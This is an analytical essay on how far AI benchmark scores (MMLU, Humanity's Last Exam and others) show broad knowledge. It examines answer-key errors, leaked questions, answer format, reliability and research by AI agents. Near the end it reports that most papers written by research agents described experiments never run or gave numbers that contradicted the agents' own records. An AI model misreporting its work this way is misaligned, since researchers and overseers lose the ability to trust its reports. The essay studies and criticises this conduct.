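Gemini 3 Pro gained about 30 points on the changed questions and 7.8 points on the whole exam, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the text-only exam. That is more than the organisers' figure of 15.4%, but some of the changes only fixed notation.

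The gains may be overstated, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find faults. This made them more likely to notice an error in the answer key that lowered models' scores than one that raised them. Some corrections are also debatable. One question is about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers must say how often the draft should be accepted if both models are the same. The original answer was "slightly less than always", because of rounding differences in the hardware. The revised answer is "always", which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

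Errors in the answer key had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points after the revision, because the model had often been confident in a correct answer that the original key marked wrong.

These errors mostly lower models' scores, so they can't explain the models' lead over people. Correcting them would raise people's scores too. If the strong mathematician's guessed 22% rose by the same proportion as DeepSeek's score, it would reach about 32%, still far below the 59.1% that Claude Fable 5.1 scored on the original exam.

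### How questions leak into training data

MMLU's questions came from free websites, so some were probably in training data before the test existed. Since then, people have copied the questions into discussions, code collections and practice sites, and developers collect training text from all of these. Developers can delete passages that match a test word for word, but they may miss translations and paraphrases. A developer could also deliberately add test questions to the training data to get a better score.

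A leak helps only on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong. If a model's honest accuracy is t and it has memorised the answers to a random share c of the questions, it scores

c + (1 − c)t.

A model that answers 85% of unmemorised questions correctly would need to have memorised 47% of MMLU to score 92%. If it answered only 73% of them correctly, the earlier estimate for an extraordinary generalist, it would need to have memorised 70%.

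Researchers can look for memorised questions in several ways. They can show a model a question without its options and see whether it produces the exact options from the test, as some models did with MMLU in an example from *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They can reword the questions, which should matter little to anyone who understands them. They can also publish half of a test and keep the other half private. If a model later does much better on the public half, it has probably seen those questions.

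Zhao and colleagues used the last two methods in a new version of MMLU. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites, filtered them, and kept 10,000 for a public set and 10,000 for a private one. Before they released the public set, nearly every model they tested had public and private scores within a point of each other, a difference expected from chance alone with sets of this size. A later model that scores several points higher on the public set may therefore have seen those questions in training.

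### Why GPT-4o lost 15 points on new questions

GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU but 73.4% on the private set of MMLU-CF. Splitting this 14.6-point drop into its parts shows that it is weaker evidence of leaked questions than its size suggests.

| Version of the test | GPT-4o's score | Fall | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | – | – |
| MMLU-CF questions before changes | 79.8% | 8.2 | Harder questions, possibly fewer leaks |
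| Reworded | 78.6% | 1.2 | Memorised wording, or mistakes in the rewording |
| Options also reordered | 77.9% | 0.7 | Memorised order, or a preference for some positions |
| Some options replaced with "None of the other choices" | 73.4% | 4.5 | A harder format |

Only the rewording and reordering test for memorisation without making the questions much harder. Together they lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points, GPT-3.5's by 2.5 and a small Llama model's by 2.0. The effect on MMLU's own questions is probably larger, since Zhao and colleagues found a steeper fall when they applied all the changes to MMLU. But that fall also includes the effect of the harder format.

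The 8.2 points are harder to interpret. GPT-4o rated nearly a third of MMLU's questions below level 4 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers aimed for an average of about 6 in the new test. They also changed the mix of subjects. Computer science makes up 13% of the private set, and GPT-4o got only 55.5% of those questions right. Wrong official answers may also explain some of the fall, because models rather than people checked the new questions for accuracy.

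The results of other models also suggest that most of the fall comes from difficulty. The 14 models that were either the largest open ones or available only through their developers each lost 13 to 19 points. If leaks were the main reason, the losses should vary more, because the developers used different training data and filters. But the models could all have seen the same popular websites, so leaks may still explain part of the 8.2 points.

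### Wrong answers as a trap for memorisation

A model that had memorised MMLU's answer key would repeat the key's mistakes, so it would score close to 100% in virology, even though more than half of the questions are faulty. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 60% on the virology questions. Gema and colleagues found that these models scored 91% to 93% on the sound questions, so they must have matched the official answer on only a little over a third of the faulty ones. That is hard to reconcile with their having memorised most of the key.

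In professional law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty questions than on the sound ones, which the researchers saw as possible evidence of memorisation. But 11 of the 18 faulty law questions and 9 of the 13 faulty formal logic questions had more than one right option. The official answer is presumably one of the right ones, so a model that had never seen the question would often choose it.

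The revision of Humanity's Last Exam provides a similar check on models from late 2025 and early 2026. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the exam, the models' scores on the changed questions rose by 30 to 40 points, whereas a model that had memorised the published answers should have lost marks. The check is imperfect because some changes were to questions rather than answers, and because models' disagreement with the official answers had helped identify the faults. Still, it makes it unlikely that the models tested had memorised the answers on a large scale.

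The exam had been public for about a year by then. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper, separately lists models released after the exam, since their developers could have seen the questions. Among these, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8%, about the same as the older o1, and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. The public questions didn't give every new model a high score, though they may have helped some.

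The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam keep a private set of questions to detect any advantage from training on the public ones. AA-Omniscience also relies mainly on private questions, and Fable 5.1 still scored 68% on it without answer options to choose from. Private questions could still leak, because testing most leading models requires sending the questions to the developer's computers. But a developer is much less likely to train on them by accident than on a test that anyone can download.

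People can also benefit from leaks. Many of MMLU's questions are practice questions for real exams, so a well-prepared candidate may have seen some of them. In a fair comparison, neither side would have seen the questions in advance, or there would at least be a record of who had.

### How much do the answer options help?

Blind guessing adds more to the score of a test-taker who knows less. By the earlier formula, the model's score of 92% on four-option questions corresponds to knowing 89% of the answers, and the person's score of 85% corresponds to knowing 80%. Removing the effect of guessing therefore widens the model's lead from seven points to about nine.

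A model may be better than a person at spotting clues, such as a right answer that is longer or more carefully worded than the others. One way to check for this is to show a model the options without the question. A related measure comes from the tests described earlier, in which the larger OLMo 2 model scored 44% on questions about events after its training data ended.

If o1 could also score 44% on questions it didn't know, its 92% would mean that it knew about 86% of the answers. The person who scored 85% would have known 80% if they guessed blindly on the rest. If they were as good as o1 at spotting clues, they would have known only 73%, and the model's lead would grow again.

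Changing the options has a larger effect than reordering them. Zhao and colleagues replaced one option with "None of the other choices" in at most half of the questions. GPT-4o's overall score fell by 4.5 points, so it lost at least nine points on the changed questions. Sometimes the replaced option was the right answer, so a test-taker had to reject all three remaining answers instead of recognising the best one. People would probably find this harder too, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test them.

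Other details of the format can affect scores even when they have little to do with knowledge. Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, scored 53.7% on the private set when it saw five worked examples first and 32.1% without them. Five examples can't have taught it the answers to another fifth of the questions, so they probably showed it how to give its answers. They raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.5 points.

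Results on free-answer questions also count against the idea that answer options explain the models' lead. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that models do better on the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on those that need an exact answer. However, only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice. Even if Fable 5.1 got all of those right by spotting clues, it would need to answer (59.1 − 24) / 76, or 46%, of the remaining questions correctly to score 59.1% overall. That is about twice the mathematician's guessed total for the whole exam.

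### Subtracting the effects from a score of 92%

The table starts with o1's MMLU score and subtracts each effect in turn. It assumes the worst case for faulty questions and uses the points GPT-4o lost for the other effects, since o1 has no published results on the changed versions of the test.

| Adjustment | Change in points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | – | 92.0% |
| Remove the faulty questions, with no credit for matching their official answers | −0.6 | 91.4% |
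| Reword the questions and reorder the options | −1.9 | 89.5% |
| Replace some options with "None of the other choices" | −4.5 | 85.0% |
| Treat the rest of the fall on MMLU-CF as leaks | −8.2 | 76.8% |

After the first two subtractions, the model scores 4.5 points above the top of the 70% to 85% range for one person. The loss from rewording and reordering would have to be more than three times as large to remove that lead.

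The full subtraction puts the model in the middle of the range, but it subtracts too much because it assumes that a harder format would not lower a person's score and that none of the 8.2-point fall comes from harder questions. If the format lowers both scores equally, it doesn't affect the comparison. The model then has 81.3% even if leaks explain all of the 8.2 points, so it still outscores anyone at 81% or below. It outscores someone at 85% only if leaks explain less than about 55% of those points.

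Newer models probably lose less when questions get harder. GPT-4o's score fell about as much on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU-CF, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview later reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro. Leaks may have raised that score, since the test's questions are public, but extra answer options and harder questions clearly don't lower every model's score as much as they lowered GPT-4o's.

Conclusions based on a small lead are much less secure. Losing 1.9 points would lower GPT-4's score from 86.4% to 84.5%, which is within the range for one person, so it may not have outscored everybody in March 2023. The same loss would leave o1 about level with the 89.8% expert estimate.

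Leaked questions are the main remaining doubt about the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, because errors in the answer key mostly lower the models' scores and multiple-choice options can explain only part of them. A model that could answer 22% of the questions without a leak, like the mathematician, would need to have memorised about 48% of the exam to reach 59.1%. If it could answer 44%, the more generous figure for a person, it would need to have memorised 27%. Comparing its scores on the public and private questions would reveal a leak of either size.

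## Do the scores show that models know more than any person?

Saying that a model knows more than any person can mean three things:

- It can answer questions in more fields than anyone can.
- It can use its knowledge reliably, so that people can count on its answers.
- It can combine fields to reach results that a specialist in one of them would not.

Models' high totals on broad knowledge tests are direct and now very strong evidence that their knowledge is broad. The evidence on reliability is mixed, because the best models still get some easy questions wrong and often answer incorrectly when they should say they don't know. The best evidence that models can combine knowledge from different fields is a small number of mathematical results. AI agents attempting open-ended research in other sciences have mostly failed.

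### More fields, but not everything a person knows

A model can outscore every person without knowing everything each person knows. Even on HLE-Diamond, where the best models probably score far above any one person, somebody knew the answer to each question the models missed. *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) mentions a question from the original exam about how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. A bird anatomist may know hundreds of such facts that a model doesn't, even if the model knows far more about everything else.

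People also know a lot that no exam covers, such as which neighbour would lend them a ladder. There's no sensible way to weigh this against facts about virology, so a claim that a model knows more than a person always depends on which questions are counted.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that tests of "general" ability are arbitrary, because their makers use whatever tasks are easy to get instead of choosing them systematically. They compare these tests to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly contains everything in the world. Grover finds a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They were writing about older tests of image recognition and language, but their criticism also fits MMLU well, since students put it together from free practice questions.

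For academic subjects, though, the choice of questions would have to be extreme to reverse the result. Suppose a model scores 85% in every subject, while a specialist scores 95% in one subject and 45% in the rest. If that subject makes up a share x of the test, the specialist draws level when

95x + 45(1 − x) = 85, so x = 0.8.

Four fifths of the questions would have to come from the specialist's own subject. Even in Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics makes up only 41% of the questions.

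### Is a model just a large library?

One view is that a model's high score is no more remarkable than the size of a library, because the knowledge came from the people who wrote the training text. An encyclopedia also contains more facts than any of its readers know, and a committee with a specialist for every subject would outscore any one person.

A model does work that an encyclopedia leaves to its reader. To answer the college biology question about a recessive gene variant with an encyclopedia, the reader would have to realise which formula applies, look it up and put the right numbers into it. A model does all of this itself, and can do the same for questions in law or music theory without anyone telling it which field is relevant.

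The point about finding the right field is weaker than it sounds, at least for exams. The solved examples before each MMLU question reveal the subject, and most exam questions would reveal it without them. For instance, a question that mentions torts is obviously about law.

Outside exams, the hardest part of a problem can be working out which field it belongs to. In the scurvy case from Microsoft's medical study, GPT-5 on its own focused on the patient's nerves and missed the link to diet. Models also often can't recall facts they have stored unless they reason first.

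A tougher test of the reply is to ask questions that nobody has answered. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, collected 500 of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions on 80 sites and kept those that were at least two years old and had many views and votes. Language models then filtered out questions that were vague, too easy or impossible to check, and human reviewers chose the final 500. The subjects include physics, history, computer science and science fiction.

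The best model's answers to 15% of the questions (75) passed an automatic check by other language models. The check was designed to reject wrong answers, not to prove the rest right, so the number of correct answers is probably lower. Human reviewers have confirmed that some of the answers were correct, and an encyclopedia alone could not have produced them.

A correct answer wasn't necessarily a discovery. Nie and colleagues accept that people may have solved some of the questions elsewhere. Other questions ask for the title of a half-remembered book. These titles are already in libraries, but they are hard to find because libraries don't index books by the bits of plot that readers remember.

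The objection is correct about committees. Humanity's Last Exam collects questions from people who could together answer nearly all of them, and no model can yet do that. Models outscore individuals, but there is no evidence that they outscore all individuals combined. However, someone with a question rarely has a committee available, and someone who does may not know which member to ask.

### Does an exam measure the same thing in a model?

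We can reasonably expect a student who does well on the bar exam to become a competent lawyer. Riemer and Peter argue that this prediction works only for people. Nearly everyone who passes has been to law school, where they also practised writing, arguing and applying rules to untidy facts. A model may have learned the rules without learning those skills.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare testing models in this way with attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but if it showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. Their technical requirement is called measurement invariance:

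F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the test result, ξ is the ability the test is supposed to measure, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of results. In other words, two test-takers with the same ability should have the same chance of getting any given score, regardless of group. Suppose lawyers who handle 70% of real cases well tend to score 75% on an exam, and a model that handles only 40% well also scores 75%. The exam could still rank the lawyers correctly, but it would overrate the model.

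GPT-4's bar exam results may be an example, because it ranked 37 percentile points higher among first-time candidates on the multiple-choice questions than on the written part. Many people do better on one part than the other, but they prepare for both in the same courses, so a gap this large is probably unusual.

In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a clearer example in the AI Snake Oil article *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy programming-contest problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried problems from different parts of 2021, GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Its training data ended that month. A person who could solve the old problems would almost certainly have solved some of the new ones.

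Models have since got much better at new problems. For instance, two AI systems got full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. But Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that a lawyer's job isn't "to answer bar exam questions all day". They argued that professional exams overemphasise subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and neglect practical skills that are harder to test.

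This criticism does little to weaken a claim about breadth of knowledge, because a broad knowledge test is supposed to measure subject knowledge. It is a much stronger objection to the idea that a model with a high score in professional medicine could do a doctor's job.

The objection is also stronger for personality questionnaires, which Sühr and colleagues mainly discuss, than for knowledge tests. In these questionnaires, people rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Some statements are reversed, so agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for being outgoing. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the normal statements and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3, which looks like an ordinary person's score. Choosing the same option every time on a four-option knowledge test gets about 25%, so a score of 92% needs a better explanation than an answering habit.

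### Do high scores on different tests go together?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If scores reflected nothing beyond the tests themselves, we would expect a model's results to vary unpredictably from one test to another. Sühr and colleagues discuss this argument and cite a 2019 study that rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests with new pictures. The models' scores changed, but their ranking stayed much the same. Later studies found similarly stable rankings under other conditions.

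Sühr and colleagues accept that tests are useful for ranking models, but doubt that their usefulness shows what they measure. The common factor behind the scores could just be the amount of text and computing power used in training, which needn't be the same as intelligence. They also point out that scores on an original test and a rebuilt one are sometimes unrelated, or even move in opposite directions, and that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. A person has had a very different education from any model, so a model's lead over people on one test may not carry over to another.

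The point about training text doesn't undermine a claim about breadth, since having read more is a good reason to know more. The point about comparisons with people is more serious. Whether a model outscores everyone depends on how high it scores, which stable rankings among models don't establish. Leading models lost many points on the new questions in MMLU-CF, but nobody gave those questions to people, so we don't know how much human scores would have fallen.

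Even two models may not be comparable if their developers trained them for different things. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, according to Sühr and colleagues. If every question counts equally, a ten-point improvement in law raises a model's overall score by about 1.3 points, nearly six times as much as the same improvement in chemistry. Training a model on legal questions would therefore raise its total without making its knowledge broader.

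### Easy questions, sixteen times each

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested how reliably models can do tasks that most people find easy. In one task, a model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front that aren't steaming. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter in each word on a neon sign. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of four closely related tasks.

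| Way of scoring | Top five of 18 models |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each prompt | 96% to 98% |
| All four prompts in a family right at least once in four attempts | 100% |
| All four prompts in a family right every time in four attempts | 85.8% on average |

The top five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on the strictest measure. Across all 18 models, this score was 7.6 to 80.1 points lower than the score that counts a prompt as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds.

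Passing a family under the strictest rule takes 16 correct answers in a row. Someone who slipped at random on one answer in a hundred would pass about 85% of the families (0.99^16), so the models' average of 85.8% is less alarming than it may seem.

The models' mistakes, however, seem to reflect specific weaknesses rather than random slips. If a model got 97% of single attempts right and its mistakes were independent, it would pass only 0.97^16, or 61%, of the families. The top models passed far more than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. In a family where such a model made any mistake, it would have got between three and four of the 16 answers wrong on average.

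Most of those weaknesses are in vision, which accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text. Most broad knowledge tests consist mainly of text, so these failures have little bearing on scores like MMLU's.

Kelly and colleagues also limited their tasks to families in which at least one of five models had failed the original task at least once in four attempts, in a way that looked absurd to a person. Their results therefore don't measure how often models fail ordinary easy questions.

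There is more reason to doubt models' reliability on hard questions, because some leading models have high hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. An expert who knows a tenth as much as a model but can say which of their own answers to trust may sometimes be more useful.

### Do models share people's common sense?

Models did much worse against individual people in a study of common sense. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used 4,407 short statements with no official answers. Each of 2,046 people rated 50 of the statements, and 35 language models rated them all. For each statement, raters answered whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would.

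Each person or model got two scores. Consensus, C, is the share of statements on which their own opinion matched the majority's. Awareness, A, is the share on which they correctly predicted the majority's opinion. The overall score is

√(C × A).

One statement was "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Of the 21 people who rated it, 12 agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so its awareness score rose and its consensus score fell.

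Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, did best. It matched or exceeded 64.5% of the people, so more than 700 of them beat it. Of the 35 models, 25 did worse than the median person, and Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third of people.

Some of those 700 people were probably lucky, because a score on only 50 statements could easily be ten points higher or lower than it would be on the full set. People also had a small advantage because their own ratings helped decide the majority opinion, although Nguyen and colleagues got similar results with a method that accounted for this. Many of the models are now old, and newer ones might do better.

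It's also debatable whether this is a test of knowledge. The nine people who disagreed with the statement about success didn't make a factual error, unlike someone who misidentifies a virus. But predicting what other people think is a useful skill, and the study shows that a model can be unremarkable at it even if it can answer questions in dozens of academic fields.

The results also give mixed support to the idea that scores on different tests rise together. Within families of related models, models ten times larger scored about 8.6 points higher on common sense. But a model's common-sense score had no clear relationship to how often users preferred its answers on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers side by side. The correlation was .22, which could easily be chance.

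### A geometry problem solved with number theory

Broad knowledge tests usually put each question under a single subject, so they barely test whether models can combine subjects. The experiment with simulated experts included questions that needed facts from two of the experts, but those facts were fictional and simple. Research results are better evidence, and the clearest so far is from May 2026.

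In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. In a plain square grid, most points have four neighbours at distance 1. You can do better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so in a large grid most points have 16 neighbours at a distance of √65.

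Erdős got slightly more than n pairs by choosing the distance more and more cleverly as the grid grows. He believed that nothing could do much better, and that the number of pairs could never grow as fast as n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. Most mathematicians agreed for nearly 80 years.

An unreleased OpenAI model proved them wrong. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model, with no special training for mathematics or for this problem. The proof uses algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers. Its main steps are as follows:

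1. The positions in a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Replace them with a much larger number system, which forms a grid in many dimensions.
2. Find a large number of steps within this grid that have length 1 in every one of its two-dimensional "shadows".
3. Take a finite piece of the grid and flatten it onto one of these shadows. Different points stay separate, and each of the chosen steps still has length 1.
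4. Repeat this with larger and larger number systems.

Suppose a system of size f gives A^f points, each with about B^f neighbours at distance 1, where A and B are constants greater than 1. Then n = A^f, and each point has about n^δ neighbours, where δ = log B / log A. The number of pairs at distance 1 grows like n^(1+δ), which contradicts Erdős's conjecture.

The hard part is to find larger and larger number systems for which A and B stay fixed. Number theorists already had tools to show that such systems exist, but nobody had expected those tools to matter for this problem. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Since 2^0.014 is about 1.01, this matches the gain that The Decoder reports, roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. The problem remains open because the best known upper limit, about n^(4/3), is much higher.

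### Why had people missed it?

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, discuss what the result shows about AI. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks a mathematician would have had to meet four conditions to find the proof:

- They spent a lot of time on the problem.
- They seriously tried to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it.
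- They thought it worth extending Erdős's construction to other number systems.
- They knew enough of the relevant number theory to see that existing results would finish the job.

If one in ten good mathematicians met each of the four conditions, and the conditions were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would meet them all. The real share may be even smaller, because people who know this part of number theory mostly work on other problems.

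Only the last of these conditions is about breadth of knowledge. The others are about time and a willingness to try an unpromising idea, so knowing two fields was necessary but probably not enough. Bloom credits the model with both "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a huge range of technical methods.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, then was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. Gowers could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have required a major new idea. Gowers doesn't claim that luck explains this result, and expects it will be hard to show that people have any mathematical ability that AI completely lacks.

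Sawin also found a simpler version of the model's proof that uses one prime number instead of several, and Bloom says the mathematicians involved made the proof significantly better. OpenAI had tried its models on a collection of Erdős's problems, so this success doesn't show how often such attempts work.

The result is strong evidence that a model can use a method from one field to solve a problem in another that specialists had failed to solve for decades. It doesn't show that a group of people couldn't have done so. A geometer and a number theorist who took the idea seriously might have found the proof together.

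### Does the Riemann proof combine fields?

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Some of the broad knowledge behind the proof therefore came from a person.

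It's too early to say exactly which ideas the proof combines. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, without a paper to explain them. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages. Two organisations that work on Lean have confirmed that it is correct, but a computer can check each step without showing a reader why the argument works.

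Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, uses automatic text and code analysis to compare how widely this proof and others draw on different fields. One measure is the effective number of fields, which is 1 if every step lies in the same field and N if the steps are spread evenly over N fields. Another is the share of links between steps that join two different fields. The second measure is more relevant here, because a proof could use five fields in five separate parts without combining them. However, Zador warns that the analysis is automatic and comes from a non-mathematician.

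In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof didn't need a new type of mathematics. That leaves a new connection as a plausible explanation. But Tao could also have been wrong, as he was in October when he said that AI still couldn't touch the problem.

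### Research without a fixed answer

A proof is unusually easy to check. In most sciences, researchers also have to choose a good question, design a study and decide whether the results mean anything. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test of this kind of work. Scientists at American national laboratories each proposed an unpublished follow-up to a paper and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The topics included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science.

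Nine leading agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks on a computer, wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agents described work they had never done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records.

Like the experts who wrote the business questions in EuroExec, these scientists set the conditions themselves, so a colleague might also have missed some. But that doesn't excuse a paper that reports invented work. Many scientists know far less than these models about fields outside their own, yet still report honestly which experiments they ran.

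In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

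The agents did all the engineering without help and suggested approaches much like those of the human researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Their own AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new. Both finished early, with more than half of the credit unspent.

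Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own solutions. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same problems when they repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software. None of these problems was a lack of knowledge. For example, an agent with half its budget left and a list of known faults already has enough information to see that it should keep working.

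Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the rejected papers, which support the claim that a gap exists. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because that requires measurements of open-ended work at two different times. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the study regularly with newer models, which would provide those measurements.

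The mathematical results suggest that the dividing line depends partly on how easy an answer is to check. Nobody told OpenAI's model to look in number theory, so it had to choose a direction, which is one of the things the research agents did badly. But in mathematics, a person or a model can try an unlikely idea and find out that it fails. In an open-ended study, a weak idea can still produce a finished paper, and someone has to recognise that it isn't good enough.
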